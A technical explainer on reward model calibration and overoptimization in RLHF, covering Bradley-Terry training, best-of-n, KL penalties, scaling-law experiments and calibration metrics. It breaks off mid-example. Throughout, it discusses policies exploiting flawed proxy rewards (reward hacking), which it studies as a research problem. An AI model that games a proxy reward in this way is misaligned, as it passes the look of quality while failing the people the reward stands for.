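# Reward model calibration as an early warning signal for overoptimization

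## What are reward models, and what is overoptimization?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to measure how good the response is. Developers of chat assistants use it as a stand-in for human judges because training a language model requires far more judgments than people can make. They first fit the reward model to human comparisons of responses, then use its scores to train the language model, which is called the policy. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

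A reward model only approximates what people want. A policy pushed hard enough towards high scores starts to produce responses that score well for the wrong reasons, such as length or a favoured format. Overoptimization is the stage at which the score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Researchers call the score being optimized the proxy reward. The gold reward is a better measure of quality, used to represent what people want.

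### Training on comparisons

The training data consist of a prompt x, a response y⁺ that a rater preferred and a response y⁻ that the rater turned down. Getting from such choices to a number takes an assumption, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It makes the chance that response A beats response B depend only on the difference between their scores:

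P(A beats B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. A margin of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance, a margin of 1 to 73% and a margin of 2 to 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average of

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

A pair that the model orders correctly with a margin of 2 adds about 0.13 to the loss, while a pair it orders incorrectly by the same margin adds about 2.13.

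This formula depends only on the margin. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) explain in *Helping or Herding?*, adding a constant C(x) to any reward model's scores therefore leaves the loss unchanged, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. The margin becomes (r(x, y⁺) + C(x)) − (r(x, y⁻) + C(x)), and the constant cancels. Because the data cannot determine C(x), raw scores don't directly measure quality. A score of 3.2 may belong to an excellent answer to one prompt and a poor answer to another.

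Doubling every score keeps the ranking of responses the same, but it also doubles the margins between scores, which raises a predicted preference probability of 73% to 88% and changes the loss. A reward model can therefore rank responses well and still attach the wrong probabilities to its rankings.

### Two ways of optimizing against the score

The simpler way is best-of-n, in which the developer samples n responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest reward. No weights change, and the arbitrary constant doesn't affect the choice because all n responses answer the same prompt.

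Best-of-n still shifts the distribution of outputs, and the standard measure of the shift is the KL divergence: the average, over responses from the new policy, of the logarithm of how much likelier each response has become. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n the KL divergence from the original policy is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000, the bound is 6.908 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats. It grows slowly with n, reaching only about 10 nats at 60,000 samples.

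Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this expression, which much of the literature had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, so even perfect selection of the better one moves the distribution by at most log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when the n samples are unlikely to contain the same response twice, a condition that long free-form answers meet more easily than yes-or-no answers.

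Reinforcement learning, the other route, changes the policy's weights. An algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) samples responses, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy π₀, so the quantity to maximize is

average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The ideal solution has a closed form. It multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r(x, y)/λ), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one, which cancels the per-prompt constant. Increasing λ keeps the policy closer to its starting point and reduces the score's influence. But the penalty doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out, and it holds the policy back even where the score is right and moving away would be an improvement.

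### The gold-model experiment

By 2022 many groups had seen overoptimization, but nobody had measured it carefully, because tracking true quality throughout a training run would have taken a huge number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labelers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of these labels for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies, using best-of-n and PPO, and measured the gold score at every stage.

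One question in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 samples, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it picked a remark about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions are noisy, though. Out of 30,000 samples, the proxy picked an answer about potholes that beat "A sponge" on the gold score as well as the proxy score. The gold score rises and then falls in a smooth curve only when it is averaged over many questions.

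Gao and colleagues wrote that curve as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and fitted two coefficients, α and β, separately for each method. Setting the slope to zero gives each peak's position and height.

| Method | Gold reward as a function of d | Peak at | Height of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(α − βd) | d = α/(2β) | α²/(4β) |
| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β log d) | d = e^(α/β − 1) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |

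In both forms, α sets the early gain and β sets the rate at which the gain erodes. The researchers chose the best-of-n form after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning form is a good empirical fit, but it cannot be right near the start of training because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

Larger reward models did better. With the policy and the data held constant, the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and β fell as the proxy grew, so the decline was gentler. More data also helped, but the effect was less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size hardly beat chance. The improvement depended on the number of distinct comparisons. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the validation loss at 0.684, against 0.693 for random guessing, while a single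 pass over 8,000 brought it to 0.655.

Two of the other results are less intuitive. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty also had no advantage over stopping early, because runs with and without it had the same gold score at any given KL divergence from the initial policy. The researchers warned that the penalty result could depend on their training settings. If it holds, a developer who sets λ is in effect choosing when to stop without knowing where the gold score peaks.

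Random error in the proxy's scores is not enough to explain why the gold reward falls instead of leveling off. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, with both the gold reward and the noise normally distributed. Selecting on the proxy then raises the gold reward by a fixed share of the proxy's gain, equal to the variance of the gold reward divided by the sum of the two variances. With equal variances, that share is one half. Whatever the variances, more proxy reward still means more gold reward on average. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the optimized policy producing responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the learned link between features and quality no longer holds. In their example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but stop being better somewhere beyond it. They did not test this interpretation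 separately, but if it is right, a warning signal would have to detect unfamiliar responses and not just noise.

### What later work confirmed and changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its start. Runs with a loose KL constraint often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The 2022 curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, did about as well, so the exact formula is probably less reliable than the general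 shape.

In 2022 there was still no scaling law for the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the earlier design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward achievable with a proxy grew like the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. According to the paper's theory, the safe KL budget should grow like log M, so doubling it requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a plain log M fitted the gold reward nearly as well as the square root (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the case for the square root rests partly on theory. Under either fit, returns on preference data diminish steeply. The experiments covered best-of-n and an idealized form of reinforcement learning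 on a fixed pool of samples, but not policy training.

A common remedy is to collect fresh comparisons on the current policy's outputs and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that, if the coefficients stay constant from round to round, k rounds would add β·d·log k to the final gold reward, so each round would add less than the one before. Later experiments agree at least in direction. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated retraining slows overoptimization, but the gains shrink over successive rounds.

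*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the largest reward gain possible for a given KL divergence. The square-root relationship is the special case in which rewards follow a normal distribution. In the paper's tests on safety and summarization, best-of-n came close to the limit, while PPO and DPO fell well short. That fits an observation from 2022 that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. The KL divergence measured with one method therefore can't be used to predict where another will peak.

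A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set is also not enough to tell how well it will work in training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied judges that compare two stories and write out a verdict instead of a score. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold model on a fixed set of story pairs. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with a judge that answered at once reached a higher peak gold rating. One policy trained with a reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803 but fell to 501 by the end of the run. The two kinds of judge also differed in their training method, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference in results.

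### Two kinds of uncertainty

If overoptimization starts where the reward model has little relevant data, we would like the model's output to indicate that. Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty, which *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates with two examples. The outcome of a coin flip is a matter of aleatoric uncertainty because it is random, and no further information would help predict it. For someone who speaks no Swahili, whether the word "kichwa" means head or tail is a matter of epistemic uncertainty. The two meanings may seem equally likely to that person, but a dictionary would resolve the uncertainty.

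Preference data contain two kinds of uncertainty. Raters may split evenly over two good summaries because their tastes differ, and a thousand more raters would split the same way. Or the reward model may have seen hardly any text like the two responses it is comparing, in which case more comparisons would help. The Bradley-Terry probability represents only the first kind. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty methods, explains that the formula treats the label as a weighted coin flip and the score behind it as a fixed number, and that a standard reward model gives a single estimate of that number with no margin of error. A stated 50% may therefore mean that raters are divided or that the model had too little relevant data. Worse, a stated 95% on an unusual response may be based on almost no relevant data.

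Gao and colleagues could plot the gold reward because they had built it. In real training, a developer sees only the KL divergence and the proxy reward. The proxy reward does not help locate the peak, since in the 2022 experiments it kept rising, roughly in proportion to d, after the gold reward had started to fall. The fitted formulas do not help either, because estimating α and β requires gold scores. The developer can pay people to judge samples from successive checkpoints, but that is slow and expensive, and small differences in quality take many labels to detect. The reward model, however, already processes every response the policy produces in training. If its outputs showed when its scores had stopped being reliable, the developer would get a warning during the run at little extra expense. Its calibration, meaning whether its predicted probabilities match how often it is right, is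 the natural first thing to check.

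## How is a reward model's calibration measured?

A reward model is calibrated if its preference probabilities match how often people make the predicted choice. Take all the pairs for which the Bradley-Terry formula gives response A a 70% chance of beating response B. If the model is calibrated, people prefer A in 70% of those pairs. The same must hold at every other probability, so the condition is

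P(people prefer A | predicted probability = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

*RewardUQ* uses this definition, which is the usual one for any model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome. It applies to averages over a particular collection of pairs and raters, so a reward model can meet it on summaries of news articles and fail it on computer code. A calibration figure therefore means little without the name of the test set.

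A calibrated reward model can give probabilities well away from 0 and 1, because people often disagree about which response is better. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites a 73% agreement rate between annotators on answers to general instructions. If all pairs were equally contested, about 84% of people would favour the more popular response in each pair, since two random raters would then agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or about 0.73. A model that gave the more popular response a 99% chance of being preferred in every pair would be badly overconfident.

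### A worked example

Researchers measure calibration on a test set of pairs that people have already compared. They sort the reward model's predictions into bins and compare each bin's average prediction with the share of pairs in which people preferred A. They group predictions because people either prefer A or they don't, so a single comparison can't confirm or refute a prediction of 70%. The table shows the results for 1,000 invented pairs, with a coin flip deciding which response in each pair is A.

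| Predicted chance that A wins | Pairs | A won | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 200 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.30 | 200 | 70 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 130 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 200 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

A reliability diagram plots the first column against the fourth. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. This model's points lie above it on the left and below it on the right, which means the model is overconfident, with probabilities more extreme than the observed frequencies.

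The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. It averages the gaps, weighting each bin b by its share of the pairs:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |observed frequency in b − average prediction in b|

Each bin in the table holds a fifth of the pairs, so the ECE is 0.2 × (0.15 + 0.05 + 0 + 0.05 + 0.15) = 0.08. The predictions are off by 8 percentage points on average. Some papers also report the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.15.

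The measured ECE depends on the bins. Wide bins can average away errors within them, while narrow bins hold few pairs and pick up chance variation. Some researchers use bins of equal width, others use bins with equal numbers of predictions, and some replace bins with a smoothed curve. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.02 on a test like this one, because 200 outcomes rarely match a probability exactly. The gaps of 0.05 in the table are about 1.5 standard errors and could easily be due to chance, whereas the gaps of 0.15 are about seven standard errors.

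ECE also has a more basic weakness, which is that a useless model can score perfectly. A model that gave every pair in the example a probability of 50% would have an ECE of zero, because A won 500 times out of 1,000. Shen and colleagues also make this point, and found that ECE fell when they corrupted the training labels.

The Brier score does not reward that kind of evasion. It is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome:

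Brier score = average of (y − p)², where y is 1 if people preferred A and 0 if they preferred B

Lower is better. The overconfident model in the table scores 0.226 and the model that always gives 50% scores 0.25, so the Brier score puts the more informative model ahead. To see why it also encourages accurate probabilities, suppose the true chance that people prefer A is q. The expected score is then

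q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

which is lowest when p equals q. The first term comes from disagreement between raters, and no model can remove it. Applying the same split to the bins in the table gives 0.216 + 0.010. The 0.010 is the cost of miscalibration, and the 0.216 is what would remain if the model replaced each prediction with the observed frequency in its bin. Most of a Brier score therefore has nothing to do with calibration, and a change in it can come from better discrimination between responses as well as from better probabilities. Reading it alongside ECE and accuracy avoids most of the confusion.

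### The order of the pair

Preference datasets usually store each pair as a chosen response and a rejected one. The model's probability that the chosen response wins can't be used as its confidence when measuring calibration, because people preferred the chosen response by definition and the outcome is therefore the same for every pair.

In the example, the model gave the chosen response a probability of 90% in 300 pairs, 70% in 260, 50% in 200, 30% in 140 and 10% in 100. If the observed frequency is 100% in every bin, the gaps are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the "ECE" is 0.396 instead of 0.08. A model that gave the chosen response 70% would have a gap of 0.3 even if 70% was right. As Shen and colleagues explain, the model's pick is automatically correct whenever the chosen response gets more than 50%, so only a perfect predictor can reach zero error.

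The faulty ECE can also fall when calibration gets worse, which would lead a developer who relied on it to prefer the worse-calibrated model. Doubling every score in the example turns predictions of 70% and 90% into about 84% and 99%. This makes the model far more overconfident and raises its real ECE from 0.08 to 0.173. The faulty ECE falls from 0.396 to 0.361 because the chosen response gets a higher probability on average.

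Shen and colleagues describe two remedies. In their own, each pair is entered twice, once with the chosen response first and an outcome of 1, and once with the rejected response first and an outcome of 0. Predictions then cover the whole range from 0 to 1. The other remedy, which they found in earlier work, takes the larger of the two probabilities as the model's confidence in its pick and checks how often that pick is right. In the example, the model has 90% confidence in 400 picks, of which 300 are right, and 70% confidence in another 400, of which 260 are right. For the remaining 200, it gives each response a 50% probability, so a random pick is right half the time on average. Both methods give an ECE of 0.08. Putting the responses in random order, as in the table, has the same effect on average.

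The Brier score avoids the problem because swapping the two responses changes p to 1 − p and y to 1 − y, which leaves the squared difference the same. The score is 0.226 whichever response in each pair is stored first.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) explains that its dataset always puts the preferred item second, so the label is always 1 and its reliability diagrams cover only half of the probability range. Scoring the model's own pick also produces a half-width diagram, so the shape alone doesn't show which probability was used. The first thing to check about any published ECE on preference data is which probability it was computed from.

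### Errors that cancel

A correctly computed ECE can still be low when the model is badly miscalibrated on particular kinds of input, because each bin pools all pairs with the same predicted probability. Suppose a model has 70% confidence in its pick for 100 pairs of computer programs and 100 pairs of poems. If it is right on 90 of the program pairs and 50 of the poem pairs, the bin's accuracy is 140 out of 200, or 70%. The bin's calibration gap is zero, even though the model is underconfident by 20 points on programs and overconfident by 20 points on poems.

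A developer who suspects a difference between programs and poems can compute the ECE for each. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, developed a way of finding such regions without knowing in advance where to look. They define the miscalibration at an input x as

δ(x) = true probability of the outcome − predicted probability

A positive δ(x) means the prediction is too low, and a negative one means it is too high. A single outcome is either 0 or 1, so it gives very little information about δ(x), but averaging over many similar inputs removes much of the noise. Deciding which inputs count as similar is difficult, because positive and negative errors in the same neighbourhood cancel. The researchers trained a small network to rearrange the language model's internal representations so that inputs with similar errors lie close together. A penalty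 stops the network from isolating each input, because doing so would only fit the noise.

The first test of the method used artificial data with three clusters, where predictions were too high in one, too low in another and correct in the third. The overall reliability diagram looked almost perfect, but the method's error estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors.

The preference test used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons of responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. Twelve language models judged pairs of responses shown in random order, and each model's prediction was the probability it gave to the answer "A". The researchers separated the test pairs with clearly positive estimated errors from those with clearly negative ones, and compared the worse group's calibration error with that of the whole test set. For Qwen3-8B, the worse group's error was 0.132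 higher, and the group made up about 36% of the test pairs. Seven of the twelve models had a difference of at least 0.06. For four others the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so hidden regions of higher calibration error are common but not universal.

Searching for the worst region can produce a difference by chance. To estimate this effect, the researchers shuffled the labels used in the search and ran it again. The difference fell from 0.117 to 0.000 for Ministral-3-14B, but only from 0.135 to 0.063 for Qwen3-8B, so the search may account for nearly half of the Qwen3-8B result. It is also unclear what the pairs in each region have in common. Because the order was random, a negative error means only that the judge gave too high a probability to the first response, and some of the pattern may reflect a preference for one position.

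These judges were prompted general language models, not reward models trained on comparisons, so the size of the effect may differ for reward models. But opposite errors can cancel in an average for either kind of model. This matters for overoptimization because a policy in training may produce most of its responses in one region, where the test-set average no longer describes the reward model's errors.

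### Published figures for reward models

Recent papers report calibration for reward models, but they often measure different things. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability for each whole-number rating from 1 to 9. The model reads a response, and its probabilities for the nine digits become the distribution. The chance that A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's:

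P(A beats B) = Σ P(A's rating is s) · P(B's rating is below s)

This ordinal probabilistic reward model can represent a divided audience with two peaks, one at a low rating and one at a high rating, which a single score cannot do. However, ties count for neither response. If two responses each have an even chance of a 7 or an 8, each beats the other with a probability of only 25%. The two probabilities don't add up to one, so the pairwise definition of calibration needs some adjustment to apply to this model.

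A second version of the model also learns from labels that mark responses as bad, normal or good. Training raises the probability it assigns to ratings of 1 to 3 for bad responses, 4 to 6 for normal ones and 7 to 9 for good ones. The paper tests calibration on RewardBench, a public set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better.

| Model | ECE | Accuracy in the calibration test | Accuracy in the main RewardBench results |
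|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B (baseline) | 26.7% | 69.6% | not given |
| Ordinal model, 32B | 10.6% | 81.0% | 91.3% |
| Ordinal model with quality labels, 32B | 5.2% | 90.9% | 88.9% |

The improvement is large, but the ECE here measures calibration across three quality levels, not the calibration of preference probabilities. The researchers combined the ratings into these levels and compared them with labels that GPT-4o and human annotators had verified. That probably explains why the two accuracy columns disagree, even reversing the order of the ordinal models. The test also favours the second version, which trained on the same three levels. An ECE of 5.2% therefore shows that the model is good at placing responses in these levels with suitable confidence, but not that a stated 70% chance of winning a comparison is right 70% of the time.

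In 2024, Shen and colleagues measured pairwise calibration on RewardBench examples, entering each pair in both orders. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the UltraFeedback dataset had an ECE of 18.3%. This measure is closer to the definition that matters for a Bradley-Terry model, but the model is older and smaller, and its ECE can't be compared directly with those in the table.

In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) ask what calibration should mean when a model ranks more than two items (label ranking). A model can be calibrated for complete rankings, for pairs, or for which items rank highest. They prove that calibration for complete rankings guarantees the other two kinds, but that neither of those two guarantees the other.

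A variation on one of their examples shows how this could affect best-of-n. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses 1-2-3, another third rank them 3-2-1, and the rest divide evenly among the other four orders. Every pair splits 50–50, so a reward model that is calibrated on pairs gives all three responses the same score, which implies that each has a one-in-three chance of being a rater's favourite. But only one rater in six puts response 2 first, so its implied chance is twice the true one, even though all the pairwise probabilities are correct.

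Thies and colleagues tested Bradley-Terry reward models from the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, where each question has one correct response out of four. They used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists, to convert the four scores into probabilities of being the best response. To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), they grouped the probabilities for all four responses into ten bins of equal width. Models with a lower ECE tended to be more accurate. The link was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. They suggest that the model's confidence is a poorer guide in those last two areas because a small mistake can make an answer completely wrong.

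Some of this correlation is probably built into the measure. When a model is overconfident in every bin, its pairwise ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, which in the worked example is 74% − 66% = 8%. A more accurate model with the same average confidence therefore has a lower ECE. The four-response version is not identical, but the same effect should apply, so a good ECE on a benchmark may mostly reflect the model's accuracy.

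Papers on RLHF also use ECE to measure how well calibrated the policy's confidence in its own answers is, which is separate from the reward model's calibration. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that reward models favoured answers with high stated confidence regardless of quality, and that PPO made the policy's stated confidence less reliable. The loss of calibration isn't always detectable. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward agreement with wrong answers, and the ECE of the policy's answer probabilities rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, which was not statistically significant.

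## What does calibration guarantee once a policy is optimized against the score?

Researchers usually measure calibration on responses that weren't selected for their scores. Optimization favours high-scoring responses, and a response can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Whether calibration still holds under that selection depends on what is calibrated and on which responses.

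### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied the same problem in business decisions. An analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are unbiased, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate, because an option is more likely to come first if its value was overestimated. Suppose three options are all worth zero and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, which is 0.85 more than the chosen option is worth. With 30 such options, the average overestimate is about 2.

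The optimizer's curse weakens when the options' true values differ. If those values are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best of the three options 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54. The 0.54 figure comes from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. Their original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which understated the curse in this case.

"Unbiased" here means that the estimates of an option average out to its true value. Calibration means that the true values of options with the same estimate average out to that estimate. In the example every option is worth zero, so an estimate of 0.85 comes from an unbiased method but is badly calibrated. Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with prior knowledge of how values are distributed, which pulls extreme estimates back towards the average. If the prior is right, the adjusted estimates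 are calibrated and the expected disappointment is zero.

### Best-of-n with a calibrated score

The same reasoning gives a guarantee for best-of-n. Write R for the true quality of a response and S for its score, and suppose that for each prompt

average of R, given that S = s, equals s

This condition requires more than calibration on pairs, because it ties the score to a fixed scale, such as the probability that an answer is correct. A raw Bradley-Terry score includes an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so it could meet the condition only by chance.

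Best-of-n draws its responses independently, so once the winner's score is known, the losing scores add no information about the winner's quality. If the score is calibrated, the winner's expected quality therefore equals its score for any n. The highest score can't fall as n grows, so average quality can't fall either. If a developer finds that quality is falling while the best score rises, the score can't be calibrated for the responses that best-of-n now chooses.

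An example of a raw score with random error shows what calibration adds. Let quality and error be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the score be their sum. The score has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the highest of 1,000 scores averages √2 × 3.24 ≈ 4.58. Quality and error have equal variances, so quality makes up half of a high score on average, and the top-scoring response has an average quality of 2.29.

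| n | Highest raw score | True quality of the winner | Quality of the best response in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

Halving every score makes the model calibrated. The top score out of 1,000 then averages 2.29, which equals the winner's average quality. But halving doesn't change the order of the responses, so best-of-n picks the same response as before. This removes the overstatement, but the winner still falls short of the best available response by an average of 3.24 − 2.29 = 0.95.

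*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the overstatement as a formula, for systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the one that tests best:

overstatement = (1 − reliability) × standard deviation of the score × expected maximum of n standard normal draws

Reliability is the share of the score's variance that comes from true quality, so the example gives 0.5 × 1.41 × 3.24 = 2.29. The paper also shows that the curse can occur with a single candidate. Suppose a change makes the system worse by an amount e, and the test's error is normally distributed with standard deviation e. If the developer keeps the change only if the test shows an improvement, the measured effect of a kept change exceeds the true effect by about 1.53e on average. A developer who keeps a training checkpoint only if its score has gone up runs the same risk.

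### Errors at the top of the score range

The guarantee requires the reward model to be calibrated at the scores that best-of-n selects, but a test-set average such as ECE gives those scores almost no weight. Suppose a model is calibrated except in the top 0.1% of its scores, where it overstates the chance of a correct answer by 50 percentage points. This error adds at most 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 to the ECE, while chance alone can produce an ECE of 0.02 on a test of 1,000 pairs. The highest-scoring of 1,000 responses falls in that top 0.1% with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, so the model overstates that response's chance of being correct by about 32 points on average. With 10 responses, the average overstatement is only half a point.

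Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, build their analysis on an exact expression for this effect. Let Q(u) be the average quality of responses whose score is higher than a fraction u of all scores for the same prompt. The expected quality under best-of-n is then

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n uⁿ⁻¹ du

The weight n uⁿ⁻¹ shifts toward the highest scores as n grows. At n = 64, about half of it lies above the 99th percentile. The formula depends only on the order of the scores, so halving them made no difference. V(n) can fall only if the curve Q decreases somewhere. A defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until n approaches 1/δ, so good results at n = 32 are weak evidence about results at n = 1,000.

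It would help a developer to know that quality won't recover once it starts to fall, but under best-of-n it can. If Q is high between the 50th and 90th percentiles, low from there to the 99.99th and high again above it, quality rises, falls and then rises again as n grows. This contradicts the claim by Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, that for any bounded true reward, true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. Gui and colleagues make the safer claim that V(n) has no more turning points than Q, which guarantees at most one turn only when Q has at most one.

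Best-of-n can amplify even a small average error. It can make a response at most n times as likely, so a mean squared error of ε² under the original policy can become as much as n·ε² among the selected responses. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use this to bound the resulting loss of quality by roughly √n · ε. With ε = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound is 0.1 at n = 100 and 1 at n = 10,000, where it guarantees nothing. They also construct cases in which the loss grows at about that rate.

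Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of reward model and task, using public data with 32 responses per prompt and known correct answers. In six combinations, all in code generation, the top-scoring eighth of responses were worse than average. With Eurus-RM-7B, correctness under best-of-n selection peaked at n = 2 and had dropped by 5.9 points at n = 32. With InternLM2-7B, any selection reduced correctness, by as much as 17.1 points. Checking the top eighth on half the data predicted well where limiting n would help on the other half, but ordinary ranking accuracy predicted it about as well. With only 32 responses per prompt, though, the top eighth is four responses, and a defect in the top 0.1% of scores would hardly ever appear.

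### When quality stops rising with the score

How Q behaves at the highest scores depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose half of all responses are good, with quality 1, and half are bad, with quality 0, and the score is quality plus error. To reach a score of 10, a good response needs an error of 9 and a bad one needs an error of 10. A score of 10 is strong evidence of quality only if an error of 10 is much rarer than an error of 9. The table gives the chance that a response is good at each score.

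| Distribution of the error | Score 2 | Score 5 | Score 10 | Score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 68% | 60% | 51% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 for good responses and 2 for bad ones | 67% | 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

With normal errors, each extra unit of error reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last, so higher scores are increasingly strong evidence of quality. With Laplace errors, which have exponential tails, each extra unit reduces the probability by the same factor, and beyond a certain point a higher score adds no information. Student's t is heavy-tailed, so the probability of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential. An error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 99, and a response with a huge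 score is little better than a random one.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when quality has no upper limit and the reward model's error is independent of it, selecting for ever higher scores raises expected quality without limit if the error is light-tailed. If the error is instead heavy-tailed and quality is not, expected quality returns to the average of unselected responses.

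They also showed that a KL penalty does not prevent this. Suppose the chance that the reward exceeds x is 1/x³ for x of at least 1. Raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds about 1.5 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. Raising the chance of a reward above a million to one in a million adds the same amount with only 0.00003 nats. If the reward were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a gain of 1.5 would require at least 1.1 nats. When the reward is heavy-tailed, as in the first case, a policy can therefore get a high average reward while its typical responses, and their quality, barely change.

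The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested did not seem to have such heavy tails. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal. A search for token sequences with extreme scores also found little to exploit. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have increased KL divergence by 13 nats and reward by less than 0.03. These models were small by today's standards, and 16,000 samples can't rule out a heavy tail that begins at one response in a million.

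If errors are light-tailed, something else must have caused the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest the cause is that error and quality are not independent. The last row of the table shows how much damage this dependence can do. The errors in that row are normally distributed and average zero for both good and bad responses, but they vary more for bad responses, so almost every extreme score belongs to a bad one. Gui and colleagues prove that under this kind of error, best-of-n can do worse than picking at random. In one of their simulations it did so even though the score ordered 83% of pairs correctly.

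### Calibration across prompts and within them

Researchers usually measure calibration over many prompts at once, whereas best-of-n compares responses to a single prompt. Suppose half of the prompts are easy and half are hard, and that every response scores either 0.9 or 0.1. Out of 10,000 responses to each kind of prompt, the high scores might divide like this:

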